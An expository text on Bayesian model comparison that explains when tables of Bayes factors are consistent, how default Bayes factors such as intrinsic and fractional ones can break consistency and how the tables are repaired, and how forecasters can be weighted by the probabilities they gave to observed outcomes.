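N's densities for the three times multiply to 0.00000521, and L's densities for their logarithms multiply to 0.0743. Dividing the second product by the first gives a "Bayes factor" of about 14,000 in favour of L, but this ratio is meaningless because N's densities are per minute and L's are per unit of log-minutes. If the analyst records the times in hours instead, N's product rises by a factor of 60³ and L's doesn't change, so the same calculation favours N by 15 to one.

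Charitidou, Fouskakis and Ntzoufras (2013), in *Bayesian transformation family selection*, give the correction. The density of the original data is the density of the transformed data times a change-of-variable factor, the Jacobian. For a logarithm, this factor is the product of $1/y_i$ over the observations. Here it is 1/(10 × 20 × 40), or 1/8000. Including it lowers the Bayes factor to 1.78, and the result is the same in any unit of time.

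A third model can expose the mistake. An exponential distribution with mean 20 has a Bayes factor of 0.72 against N, and L, with the correction, has one of 2.46 against the exponential. Their product, 1.78, should equal the Bayes factor for L against N, so an entry of 14,000 there is inconsistent with the other two. But if the analyst leaves out the correction everywhere, L has the same wrong number in every comparison, so the table is consistent and L gets nearly all the weight.

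*Cross-validation FAQ* (Vehtari, 2020) says that models of a continuous outcome can be compared only if they have exactly the same outcome variable, and notes that two R packages check this with a hash of the data. This advice was written for cross-validation scores but applies equally to Bayes factors. Vehtari also warns against comparing a density with a probability, for example a normal model of log counts with a Poisson model of the counts, unless the analyst first converts the continuous model into probabilities for intervals. *LOO-CV on transformed data*, a software tutorial, fits the same model to y and to log y. The parameter estimates agree, but the scores differ. With the three waiting times, scoring model L in these two ways would give a Bayes factor of 8,000 to one between the model and itself.

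### One model against the rest

People often want a single number for one model against all the others together. In general there isn't one. "A or C" is a composite hypothesis, and the probability it gives to the data is an average of A's and C's, weighted by how plausible each was to begin with:

$$p(D \mid A \text{ or } C) = \frac{p(A)\, p(D \mid A) + p(C)\, p(D \mid C)}{p(A) + p(C)} .$$

The Bayes factor for B against "A or C" is 2.28 if nearly all of the prior weight on "A or C" belongs to A, 2.56 if A and C share it equally, and 2.94 if nearly all of it belongs to C. Three people who agree about every model and about the prior weight of B can therefore disagree about how strongly the tosses support B.

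*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, an online post, presents this as surprising because it seems to undermine the separation between the evidence, which an expert can report, and the prior, which is up to the reader. In its example, an expert on the origin of COVID-19 reports separate figures for a laboratory accident, a natural spillover and a designed weapon, but no single figure for "laboratory or not" will serve every reader. One commenter called this a common mistake in applying Bayes' theorem rather than a paradox, which seems right. The post still draws the right practical lesson, that beliefs in the parts of a composite hypothesis add up, whereas the probabilities of the data under each part have to be averaged.

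In the worst case, whether the evidence favors a model depends on the alternative. Another commenter imagines a coin that is fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and that lands heads. Someone who began with probability one half each on fair and two-headed should now think "fair" less likely, while someone who began with one half each on fair and two-tailed should be certain the coin is fair.

The Bayes factor against "the rest" can even change direction for one person as the data accumulate. In another example from the comments, somebody rolls one, five or six twenty-sided dice and announces the highest number. With equal prior weights, a first announcement of 20 multiplies the odds on five dice by 1.44, mostly because a 20 is so unlikely with one die. If they roll the same dice again and announce another 20, it multiplies the odds by 0.98. The pairwise Bayes factors are the same for both rolls,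 but after the first roll most of the remaining weight is on six dice, and a 20 is a little more likely with six dice than with five.

Composite hypotheses have caused a longer dispute. In the coin example with equal prior weights, A goes from 0.333 to 0.247, keeping 74 per cent of its weight, while "A or C" goes from 0.667 to 0.438, keeping only 66 per cent. By that measure the data support A more than a hypothesis that must be true whenever A is. *How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) answers that belief in "A or C" must be at least as high as belief in A, and it is, at 0.438 against 0.247. Evidence is a change in belief, and a part can keep a larger share of its weight than the whole whenever it keeps a larger share than the remainder. Here the remainder, C, keeps 57 per cent. Lavine and Schervish raised the objection in 1999, and according to Robert they meant only that decisions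 of this kind should use the posterior probabilities.

The biologist Alan Templeton went further and argued that the weight formula is illogical when models overlap, because adding their marginal likelihoods counts the overlap twice. Robert replies that the marginal likelihoods are on the same scale and can be added. As with models C and A, the larger model gives zero probability to the value that the simpler one fixes, so there is no overlap to subtract. This answers the mathematical objection, but an analyst who lists near-copies of a model still has the problem of duplicates.

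### Consistent weights that Bayes' theorem did not produce

Pairwise consistency is necessary for Bayesian weights, and it falls well short of being sufficient. Any rule that gives each model its own positive score and then takes ratios will pass. Two popular rules do just that. Both start with $\hat L$, the probability of the data at the model's best-fitting parameter values, and then penalize the model for its k parameters. With n observations the scores are

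$$\text{AIC: } \hat L \times e^{-k} \qquad\qquad \text{BIC: } \hat L \times n^{-k/2} .$$

AIC is Akaike's information criterion, and BIC is the Bayesian information criterion. Software usually prints −2 times the logarithm of these scores. Kass and Raftery describe BIC as a rough approximation to the logarithm of the Bayes factor that doesn't require evaluating any priors. AIC instead comes from an argument about estimating how far each model is from the truth.

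Link and Barker (2006), in *Model Weights and the Foundations of Multimodel Inference*, compared the rules on brown trout tagged in a New Zealand stream in June 1987. The question was whether a fish's sex or length affected its chance of returning a year later. They fitted five models and computed the Bayes factors by simulation, with priors that kept the total uncertainty equal across models. With equal prior weights the results were:

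| Model | Bayes factors | BIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant return rate | 0.894 | 0.920 | 0.255 |
| Length | 0.072 | 0.057 | 0.257 |
| Sex | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.098 |
| Sex and length | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| Sex, length and their interaction | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.296 |

All three columns come from consistent tables. BIC is close to the Bayes factors for the simple models but poor for the largest one. It favors the constant model over the largest by 3,724 to one, while the Bayes factor is 390 to one. AIC gives the two models about equal weight.

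Link and Barker then worked backwards. If a set of weights is to be the outcome of Bayes' theorem, what prior weights must the analyst have started with? Dividing the AIC score by the BIC score gives a hidden prior weight proportional to

$$n^{k/2} e^{-k} = \left( \frac{\sqrt n}{e} \right)^{k} .$$

For the trout, each additional parameter multiplied a model's prior weight by about 16. The largest model began with 94 per cent of the weight, and the prior odds against the constant model were 4,621 to one. Those odds use BIC's approximation to the Bayes factors. With the Bayes factors in the table's first column, they are about 580 to one, which is still a strong prior preference, even though the analyst thought they had none.

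The hidden prior favours larger models more strongly as the sample grows. For each useless parameter, BIC's penalty divides a model's weight by √n and the hidden prior multiplies it by √n/e, so together they divide it by e, whatever the sample size. If the simpler of two models is true, AIC weights therefore never converge on it. Link and Barker trace the prior to Burnham and Anderson, the best-known advocates of AIC weights in ecology, who regard the truth as infinitely complex and call priors of this kind "savvy". On that view, it makes sense to favour larger models as data accumulate. Link and Barker see some appeal in the idea, and object mainly to people adopting it unknowingly.

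Their Bayes factors also depended on the choice of prior. When they gave every coefficient a very wide prior, with variance 1,000, the Bayes factor for the constant model against the largest model rose from 390 to about 564,000, although the parameter estimates barely changed. The table under this prior is also consistent. The test can detect a prior that changes between comparisons, but not an unreasonable prior that stays the same.

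### Analysing the data in pieces

Bayes factors also have to agree with themselves when the data arrive in batches. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) gives the rule for two batches:

$$B_{ij}(D_1, D_2) = B_{ij}(D_1) \times B_{ij}(D_2 \mid D_1) .$$

The last term is the Bayes factor for the second batch after each model has updated its parameters on the first. The proof applies the cancellation from the toss-by-toss calculation for model C to each model in turn.

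*Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part III*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, compares a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias, using the same uniform prior as model C. The data are five heads followed by five tails. The heads favour the unknown coin by 5.33 to one. By then the unknown coin's prior has moved strongly towards heads, so it predicts the tails very badly, and the tails favour the fair coin by 14.44 to one. Dividing 14.44 by 5.33 gives 2.71 in favour of the fair coin, the same as analysing all ten tosses at once. Splitting the tosses any other way gives the same total.

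The prior must be updated between batches. If a second laboratory had received only the five tails and started again from the uniform prior, it would have reported 5.33 to one for the unknown coin, just as the first did. Multiplying the two Bayes factors gives 28 to one for the unknown coin, although the combined data favour the fair one. Published Bayes factors from separate studies can safely be multiplied only when neither model has unknown parameters that the studies share. The earlier instalment, *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*, uses the example to defend the sensitivity to priors that critics dislike, since the prior for the second batch contains the information from the first.

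Batch coherence doesn't single out Bayes' theorem either. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) considers a wider family of batch-coherent rules, which update beliefs using any measure of loss, not just the log score, multiplied by an adjustable constant. For example, keeping the log score but setting the constant to one half takes the square root of every Bayes factor for the coin. The roots still multiply correctly around any triple and across any batches, but they give A, B and C weights of 0.295, 0.445 and 0.260 instead of 0.247, 0.562 and 0.191. Ordinary Bayes fixes the constant at one because any other value would replace the probability that each model gave to the data with a power of that probability.

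## Methods that produce inconsistent Bayes factors, and how the tables are repaired

Some inconsistent tables come from mistakes, but many come from methods that statisticians designed to replace the ordinary Bayes factor, which they found too sensitive to the priors on the parameters. The substitutes depend less on those priors, but several of them break the rules that a consistent table must satisfy.

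### What a wide prior costs

Suppose a hundred measurements average 0.3, and each has a random error with standard deviation 1. Model 1 fixes the true mean at 0. Model 2 leaves it unknown, with a normal prior centred on 0 with variance K. Berger and Pericchi (2001), in *Objective Bayesian Methods for Model Selection*, use this pair to warn against vague priors. For n measurements with average x̄, the Bayes factor is

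$$B_{21} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK+1}} \exp\left( \frac{n \bar x^2}{2} \times \frac{nK}{nK+1} \right) .$$

| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor for model 2 against model 1 | Estimate of the mean under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.57 | 0.297 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.300 |

Each time the prior gets ten times wider, the Bayes factor falls to about a tenth of its previous value. With the same measurements, it goes from nearly nine to one in favour of model 2 at the top of the table to eleven to one against it at the bottom, while the estimate hardly changes.

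O'Hagan (1995), in *Fractional Bayes Factors for Model Comparison*, explains why more data does not stop a Bayes factor from depending on the width of the prior. A smooth prior is nearly flat over the narrow range of values that the data support, so it barely affects the estimate. But the marginal likelihood depends on the prior's height in that range, so making the prior ten times wider divides the marginal likelihood by about ten, however many measurements there are. The problem grows with the number of parameters. Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012), in *Criteria for Bayesian Model Choice with Application to Variable Selection*, note that a prior scale wrong by a factor of 2 matters little in one dimension, but in fifty the error is a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

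An improper prior is the extreme case, because its integral is infinite and its height is therefore arbitrary. A flat prior of one per metre and a flat prior of one per centimetre express the same ignorance about a length, but the second is a hundred times higher. If the mean in the example has a flat prior of height c, the Bayes factor for model 2 is 22.6c, which can be any positive number. When both models have improper priors, the Bayes factor contains the ratio of two arbitrary constants.

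The constant cancels if it appears in every model. Harold Jeffreys therefore gave an improper prior to the size of the random error, which was in both of his models, and a proper prior to the mean, which was in only one. *Robust Bayesian variable selection with sub-harmonic priors* relies on the same argument for the intercept and error size in regression. But a parameter with the same name can mean different things in different models. In Berger and Pericchi's example, one model predicts a car's fuel consumption from its weight, and another from its weight and engine size. Heavy cars tend to have large engines, so the coefficient for weight is larger in the first model, and an expert might centre its prior on 0.8 there and on 0.5 in the second.

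### Should anyone want to remove the sensitivity?

A post on Bayesian Spectacles argues that Bayes factors are coherent because they are sensitive to the prior. In its example, the five tails could outweigh the five heads only because the heads had reshaped the prior. The post adds that there can be no limit on this correction. After a thousand heads, a thousand tails would have to undo overwhelming evidence in the wrong direction, which a method that barely depended on the prior could not do. The author speculates that every other method of comparing models is either equivalent to the Bayes factor or incoherent.

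The argument is sound, but a prior with standard deviation 100 is as coherent as one with standard deviation 1, so coherence does not help someone who has no idea which to use.

Dennis Lindley, in the discussion printed with O'Hagan's paper, objected that a flat prior over the whole number line doesn't even determine the probability that the parameter is positive. On the interval from −n to pn, a flat prior makes that probability p/(1 + p). This stays the same as n grows, and p can be any positive number. In his view, anyone who puts a flat prior on the parameter and also states a probability for the model is therefore contradicting themselves. He thought the scientist should think harder and supply their own prior.

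Berger and Pericchi reply that with many models nobody can supply careful priors for every parameter of every model, and that virtually all the analyses they see use default methods. Averaging the models doesn't avoid the difficulty. Another discussant, W. R. Gilks, prefers predicting from many models to choosing one, but notes that averaging still requires each model's marginal likelihood.

### Spending data to fix the constant

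One of the default methods uses data that nobody has observed. Spiegelhalter and Smith proposed in 1982 that the analyst imagine the smallest experiment that would let both models learn their parameters, with the result that most favours the simpler model. Such a small experiment could hardly tell the models apart, so they set its Bayes factor to 1. If $B^N$ is the Bayes factor computed blindly with the improper priors, and $y_0$ is the imaginary sample, the corrected version is

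$$B_{ij} = B^N_{ij}(x) \times B^N_{ji}(y_0) .$$

The arbitrary constants cancel because they enter the two factors in opposite ways. For the hundred measurements, the imaginary experiment is a single measurement of 0, and the resulting Bayes factor is 9.0 in favour of model 2.

It is hard to decide what the smallest experiment is. O'Hagan takes a regression with one predictor, where the imaginary experiment has to include a value of the predictor. Whatever the real data, the method's support for the larger model grows without limit as that value increases, and its support for the smaller model does so as the value shrinks towards zero. Spiegelhalter and Smith had capped the value at 1, but O'Hagan saw no justification for that limit.

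Berger and Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor, which they published in 1996, uses real data. A minimal training sample is a subset just large enough to turn every model's improper prior into a proper posterior. The analyst updates on the training sample x(ℓ), then computes an ordinary Bayes factor from the rest of the data, and the result is

$$B_{ij}(\ell) = B^N_{ij}(x) \times B^N_{ji}(x(\ell)) .$$

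For a given training sample this is a genuine Bayes factor, and it satisfies every consistency rule. But it depends on which observations the analyst picks. The remedy is to compute it for all L possible training samples and average:

$$\text{arithmetic: } \frac1L \sum_\ell B_{ij}(\ell) \qquad \text{median: } \operatorname{med}_\ell B_{ij}(\ell) \qquad \text{geometric: } \Big( \prod_\ell B_{ij}(\ell) \Big)^{1/L}$$

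O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor avoids picking observations. If a training sample contains m of the n observations, the probability it gives to each parameter value is roughly the probability of the full data raised to the power b = m/n. So he replaces the training sample with that power. With $h_i$ for the improper prior and $f_i$ for the probability of the data given the parameters, each model gets the score

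$$q_i(b) = \frac{\int h_i(\theta_i)\, f_i(x \mid \theta_i)\, d\theta_i}{\int h_i(\theta_i)\, f_i(x \mid \theta_i)^b\, d\theta_i} , \qquad B_{ij} = \frac{q_i(b)}{q_j(b)} .$$

O'Hagan compared these methods on fifteen differences in height between pairs of plants that Charles Darwin had grown. He divided them by 20, and tested a mean of exactly 1 against an unknown mean with a flat prior, assuming a standard deviation of 1. The example is deliberately hard, because the data contain several outliers and vary more than the models allow. With a single plant pair as the training sample, the Bayes factor for the fixed mean ranges from 3.85 to 48,968. The combined versions give:

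| Method | Fixed mean against free mean | Free mean against fixed mean | Product (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,364 | 0.151 | 508 |
| Geometric | 20.1 | 0.050 | 1 |
| Median | 4.87 | 0.205 | 1 |
| Fractional, b = 1/15 | 3.81 | 0.262 | 1 |

O'Hagan prints 20.8 for the geometric version, but his formula gives 20.1. The two entries in the arithmetic row are inconsistent. With equal prior weights, the first gives the fixed mean a probability of 99.97 per cent, which leaves 0.03 per cent for the free mean, but the second gives the free mean 13 per cent.

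The fractional result depends on the choice of b. O'Hagan suggests the size of a minimal training sample divided by n when the priors and the data are trustworthy, and larger values, up to about 1/√n, when they are not. On Darwin's data, these choices give Bayes factors from 3.81 to 1.94. Steffen Lauritzen complained in the discussion that the freedom to choose b gives great scope for manipulation. O'Hagan answered that the range is at least bounded, and that the Bayes factor nearly always stays on the same side of 1.

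### Which of the rules each method keeps

The arithmetic mean can give inconsistent Bayes factors even for two models, because the average of some numbers is generally not the inverse of the average of their inverses. Berger and Pericchi therefore require the more complex model to be in the numerator. For Darwin's data, the analyst averages the factors for the free mean and then inverts the result, which gives 6.62. This rule ensures consistency for two models when one contains the other. When neither contains the other, it doesn't always identify the more complex model, and it doesn't ensure consistency among three models.

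Three made-up training samples show what happens with three models:

| Training sample | i against j | j against k | i against k | Product of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 6 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Arithmetic mean | 3 | 3 | 6.67 | 9 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 2.29 | 2.29 | 5.24 | 5.24 |

Every training sample is consistent on its own, and only the geometric mean preserves this, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is an average of logarithms, and averages of sums add up. It equals the ratio of one score per model:

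$$g_i = \frac{m^N_i(x)}{\Big( \prod_\ell m^N_i(x(\ell)) \Big)^{1/L}} ,$$

where $m^N$ is the marginal likelihood under the improper prior. A. F. M. Smith found a further reason to like it. He asked which of two models should predict the rest of the data after a minimal training sample, with the log score as the measure of success. Averaging the difference in log score over training samples gives the logarithm of the geometric intrinsic Bayes factor.

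The fractional Bayes factor also assigns one score per model, so it too satisfies the three-model rule, as long as b is the same in every comparison. If the analyst sets b for each pair from the number of parameters in the larger model, the scores change from pair to pair. Berger (2012), in *Lecture 6*, therefore sets b from the largest model on the list. The geometric intrinsic Bayes factor likewise needs every comparison to use the same training samples. The imaginary samples of Spiegelhalter and Smith depend on the pair of models, and Berger notes that the resulting Bayes factors are not guaranteed to satisfy the rule.

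| Method | $B_{ij} = 1/B_{ji}$ | Three-model rule | Batch coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary training sample | Yes | Only with one sample for all models | Yes, if the sample stays fixed |
| One real training sample | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the sample stays fixed |
| Arithmetic intrinsic | No | No | No |
| Median intrinsic | Yes, with an odd number of training samples | No | No |
| Geometric intrinsic | Yes | Yes, with the same samples for all pairs | No |
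| Fractional | Yes | Yes, with the same b for all pairs | No |

Two measurements are enough to show the batch failures. Suppose the first is 0 and the second is 2, and model 1 again fixes the mean at 0 while model 2 has a flat prior. One measurement is a minimal training sample, so after the first, no data are left to compare the models and the fractional Bayes factor is 1. Model 2 now predicts a second measurement near 0, with some uncertainty. The ordinary Bayes factor for the second measurement is 0.52 for model 1 against model 2, so the updated Bayes factor should be 1 × 0.52 = 0.52. When applied to both measurements at once, the fractional method gives 0.86 and the geometric method gives 1.41.

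Berger and Pericchi's analysis of the fractional method explains the discrepancy. In this problem the fractional Bayes factor equals an ordinary Bayes factor whose prior for the mean has variance (1/b − 1)/n. With b = 1/n the variance is 0 after one measurement, one half after two, and close to 1 after many, so the prior changes every time data arrive. O'Hagan acknowledged that his method is hard to apply coherently as data accumulate and called this its only real drawback. An average over training samples can pass the batch test if the analyst draws them only from the first batch, but the answer then depends heavily on that batch.

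### One base model for everything

The simplest repair is to compute each model's Bayes factor against one base model and get the rest by division. Berger recommends this for the median version. He divides each model's median Bayes factor against the base by the total, as in the weight formula. For a regression with four possible predictors, this gives a weight of 0.276 to the best model, which has two predictors, and 0.049 to the model with all four.

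Division guarantees a consistent table, but the weights here depend on which model is the base. Bayarri and colleagues say that any model could serve as the base if the Bayes factors were genuine. With the medians in the made-up example, model i gets a weight of 0.60 if i is the base, 0.57 if j is, and 0.67 if k is.

In regression, the base is usually either the null model, with no predictors, or the full model, with all of them. Casella and Moreno (2006), in *Objective Bayesian Variable Selection*, argue for the full model. They say that the full list of predictors comes from the subject matter, and the analyst asks whether a smaller set would do. Each smaller model is then the hypothesis under test, and the prior for the full model can be centred on it. But this means that the full model's prior changes with each comparison, the problem that led Liang and colleagues to prefer the null model.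 The null model seems the better base for computing weights, because every other model then needs only one prior, the one used in its comparison with the null.

The full model solves a different problem when the models don't contain one another. A model that predicts fuel consumption from weight alone and one that predicts it from engine size alone are not nested, so neither is clearly the more complex. Both are special cases of the model with weight and engine size. Berger and Pericchi call this larger model the encompassing model and compare every candidate with it, even if nobody believes it. If $M_0$ is the encompassing model, the definition is

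$$B_{ji} = \frac{B_{0i}}{B_{0j}} .$$

They concede that the resulting table does not come from a single assignment of priors, because the encompassing model's prior changes with the model it is compared to, but they do not consider this a particularly serious flaw.

Berger applied an encompassing version to a trial in which 53 patients received two drugs that lower blood pressure. The three hypotheses were that the drugs were equally good, that the first was better and that the second was better, each with a prior weight of one third. After two patients, the minimal training sample, all three weights were still 0.333. After twelve, the weight on "equally good" was 0.203, and the weight on one of the drugs being better was 0.739. After all 53, the weight on "equally good" was 0.740. The weights are usable at every stage, though each set is calculated afresh instead of by updating the previous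 one.

### One prior for each model

A more thorough repair is to replace the method with actual priors that give similar Bayes factors. Berger and Pericchi define an intrinsic prior as one whose ordinary Bayes factor matches a default Bayes factor when there is a lot of data. If each model keeps the same prior across all comparisons and batches, the Bayes factors satisfy all the consistency rules.

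The derivation is short for the test of a mean of 0. Imagine one measurement y drawn from the null model, so that y is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Updating the flat prior on y gives a normal distribution for the unknown mean, centred on y with variance 1. Averaging over all the values that y might have taken gives

$$\theta \sim N(0,\, 1 + 1) = N(0, 2) .$$

This is the intrinsic prior for the arithmetic version. With it, the hundred measurements favour model 2 by 6.2 to one. Darwin's fifteen observations, with the prior centred on 1, favour the fixed mean by 5.5 to one. The arithmetic method gave 6.62 with the models in the correct order, so it was a fair approximation even with so few observations.

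The other versions imitate real priors less well. The median version corresponds to a prior that integrates to about 1.26 instead of 1, which favours the larger model by 26 per cent. The fractional version is exact here, but its implied prior integrates to about 1.77 when the size of the random error is also unknown. Berger and Pericchi see little practical concern in a bias of 26 per cent. That is reasonable for two models, since the difference between a Bayes factor of 4 and one of 5 shouldn't change a decision.

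The same construction works for many models if they all share one distribution for the imaginary data. The doctoral dissertation *Development of expected posterior prior distributions for model comparisons* calls the resulting priors expected posterior priors and finds that they give coherent comparisons among any number of models. If one model is nested in all the others, its predictions can supply the imaginary data. Clare (2024), in *A Universal Robust Bound for the Intrinsic Bayes Factor*, sets out a variant that averages over training samples from the real data instead. Its Bayes factors are consistent for a given data set, but the priors depend on the data they are meant to predict, so adding observations changes the priors.

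In regressions with very many predictors, even one comparison per model can require too much computation. *Posterior model probabilities via path-based pairwise priors* (Berger and Molina, 2005) links the models by a path. Each link compares two models that differ by one predictor, using priors chosen for that pair, and multiplying the Bayes factors along the path gives a Bayes factor between any two models. If each model joins the path at only one point, there are no closed loops, so the Bayes factors cannot contradict one another. A different path could give different weights, because a model's prior may change from one link to the next.

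### Repairing a table that is already inconsistent

Sometimes the analyst has only the table. Suppose $B_{12}$ is 3, $B_{23}$ is 2 and $B_{13}$ is 4, where the rule requires 6. Dividing by the total gives a different answer for each base, and a compromise is available:

| Method | Weight of model 1 | Weight of model 2 | Weight of model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | 0.632 | 0.211 | 0.158 |
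| Base model 2 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| Base model 3 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Row geometric means | 0.625 | 0.238 | 0.137 |

The last row uses the full table, with 1s on the diagonal and the inverses below it. Model 1's row is 1, 3, 4; model 2's is 1/3, 1, 2; and model 3's is 1/4, 1/2, 1. The geometric means of these rows are 2.289, 0.874 and 0.5, and dividing each by their total gives the weights.

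This is a least-squares solution. *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method* (2017) traces it to work by Crawford and Williams and by De Graan in 1980. The method looks for the weights whose ratios come closest to the table on a logarithmic scale, by minimizing

$$\sum_{i<j} \left( \log B_{ij} - \log w_i + \log w_j \right)^2 .$$

Only the ratios of the weights matter, so we can require their logarithms to sum to zero and rescale the weights at the end. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero then makes $\log w_i$ the average of the logarithms in row i, so before rescaling $w_i$ is the row's geometric mean. Here the three Bayes factors are inconsistent by a factor of 1.5, and the method spreads this discrepancy equally by changing each one by a factor of 1.145, the cube root of 1.5. The repaired Bayes factors are 2.62, 1.75 and 4.58, and the first two multiply to the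 third.

The compromise is also an average over the possible bases. A spanning tree is a minimal set of comparisons that links all the models, and each tree gives its own set of weights. *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (2017) proves that the least-squares weights equal, after rescaling, the geometric mean of the weights from all the spanning trees. Three models have three such trees, one for each base. Four models have sixteen, twelve of which are chains with no single base. The theorem also covers tables with missing entries, provided the remaining comparisons connect every model.

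Whether the repair makes sense depends on why the table is inconsistent. It suits judged ratios, such as an expert's pairwise estimates of how many times more important one criterion is than another. *A survey of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2018) reports that Keeney and Raiffa, two founders of decision analysis, recommended asking more questions than necessary because they expected the answers to contradict each other and the contradictions to make people think again. Thomas Saaty, who devised the analytic hierarchy process, accepted a table if its inconsistency was at most a tenth of what random entries produce. The table above scores about 0.02 and would pass. The survey also reports disagreement about whether correcting judgments automatically makes them more reliable, so it is safer to go back to the expert when possible.

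An overall score can hide one bad entry in a large table. *A general formulation for some inconsistency indices of pairwise comparisons* (Brunelli and Fedrizzi, 2018) shows that several popular indices have a common form. They compute $B_{ij} B_{jk} / B_{ik}$ for every triple, score its distance from 1, and combine the scores, for example by averaging them or keeping the worst. The worst triple is more useful than the average for finding a mistake.

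Numerically estimated Bayes factors can also be inconsistent, because some simulation methods estimate the ratio for each pair of models directly, and each estimate has its own random error. The approximate sizes of these errors are known, and the repair should use them. Suppose the logarithms of $B_{12}$ and $B_{23}$ have standard errors of 0.05 and the logarithm of $B_{13}$ has a standard error of 0.5. Weighted least squares divides the discrepancy in proportion to the squared standard errors, so 98 per cent of it goes to $B_{13}$, which rises from 4 to 5.95. The model weights become 0.665, 0.223 and 0.112, almost the same as when model 2 is the base, because using that base avoids the unreliable comparison. A discrepancy many times larger than the standard errors has a cause other than chance, and averaging will not correct it.

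With default Bayes factors or shifting priors, the discrepancy is not random, and there may be no true value between the conflicting ones. In the coin table where C's prior changed between comparisons, row geometric means give A, B and C weights of 0.262, 0.492 and 0.246, which changes the Bayes factor of B against A from 2.28 to 1.88. A and B have no unknown parameters, so 2.28 was exactly right, and the repair made it wrong because of an error involving C.

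A repaired table therefore only approximates Bayes' theorem. Its entries are the ratios of some set of positive numbers, as the consistency theorem requires, but those numbers need not be the probabilities that any stated models gave to the data. The right repair for the coin is to choose one prior for C and recompute. The error in a forecast may still be small. With C's uniform prior for the next toss, the repaired weights give heads a probability of 0.639 and the correct weights give 0.644. The two are close because B and C make nearly the same prediction.

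## Weighting forecasters by the probabilities they gave to what happened

Bayes' theorem can weight weather forecasters against each other even if they have no equations, and so no parameters or priors. It needs only one number from each forecaster, the probability she gave to the observed data. If she announces a chance of rain every morning, that number is the product of the probabilities she gave to what happened each day.

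The pieces multiply, just as model C's ten one-toss predictions of the coin did. Write $p_{it}$ for the probability that forecaster i gave to what actually happened on question t. Over T questions, the product

$$P_i = p_{i1} \times p_{i2} \times \dots \times p_{iT}$$

plays the part of the marginal likelihood, and the Bayes factor between two forecasters is $P_i / P_j$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the forecaster's total log score, so the log Bayes factor is the difference between two total log scores. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, credit the log score to I. J. Good's work of 1952.

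People began to treat experts this way early on. A timeline in *BMA* (2006), a set of course slides on Bayesian model averaging, lists a 1965 distribution that combines the opinions of two experts, essentially as a weighted average. It comes from Harry Roberts, who published the article *Probabilistic prediction* that year.

A. Philip Dawid developed a general theory of this approach in 1984 and called it "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, he allows the forecasts to come from a fixed formula, a statistical model re-estimated daily, a habit of using whichever model has done best so far, or no system at all. Judges should consider only the forecasts made for the outcomes that occurred. People can therefore be weighted too, even though they, unlike models, don't assign a probability to every possible data set. A weather forecaster's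 weight doesn't depend on what she would have said on Thursday if Wednesday had been dry, which nobody knows. The comparison also doesn't require any forecaster to be right about how the weather works.

The timing of forecasts matters because multiplying probabilities that a forecaster gave all at once treats the questions as independent. Suppose she thinks one party will probably win both of two neighbouring states or neither, and gives it an even chance in each. If she announces both probabilities in advance and the party wins twice, their product is 0.25, although she thought a double win had a chance of nearly one half. If she hears the first result before forecasting the second, she will give a second win a probability near 1, and the product will be close to one half, which matches her belief.

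### Three forecasters and five questions

Dora, Eric and Fay start with equal weights and answer five questions, learning each result before the next question. For each question, the table gives the probability each forecaster assigned to what happened, the combined forecast's probability for that outcome, and the updated weights.

| Question | Dora | Eric | Fay | Combined | Dora's weight | Eric's weight | Fay's weight |
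|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.767 | 0.348 | 0.261 | 0.391 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.752 | 0.324 | 0.208 | 0.468 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.413 | 0.471 | 0.303 | 0.227 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.809 | 0.523 | 0.224 | 0.252 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.623 | 0.420 | 0.216 | 0.364 |
| Product | 0.151 | 0.078 | 0.131 | 0.120 | | | |

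The last row of weights is each forecaster's product divided by the total of the three. The same weights come from updating after every question, by the rule

$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} \times \frac{\text{forecaster's probability for what happened}}{\text{combined probability for what happened}} .$$

A forecaster gains weight by giving the outcome a higher probability than the group did. Dora lost weight on question 2 even though she gave the outcome 0.7, because the group gave it 0.752.

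On four of the five questions, no forecaster gave what happened a higher probability than Fay did, but she still finishes behind Dora. On question 3 she gave what happened only 0.2, and her weight fell from 0.468 to 0.227. If she had given it 0.5, she would have finished with a weight of 0.589, and if she had given it 0.01, with 0.028. Suppose she had given it 0.01 and a rival had given it 0.6. If she then gave 0.9 to what happened on every later question and the rival gave 0.8, each question would multiply her odds against the rival by 1.125, and she would need 35 questions to recover the loss.

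A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that happens has a weight of zero from then on, because no later success can raise a product of zero. One slip therefore outweighs any amount of good work. This seems harsh, but a forecaster who calls something impossible has made a claim that one event refutes. An organizer who expects people to use "impossible" loosely can refuse to accept 0 and 1 as answers.

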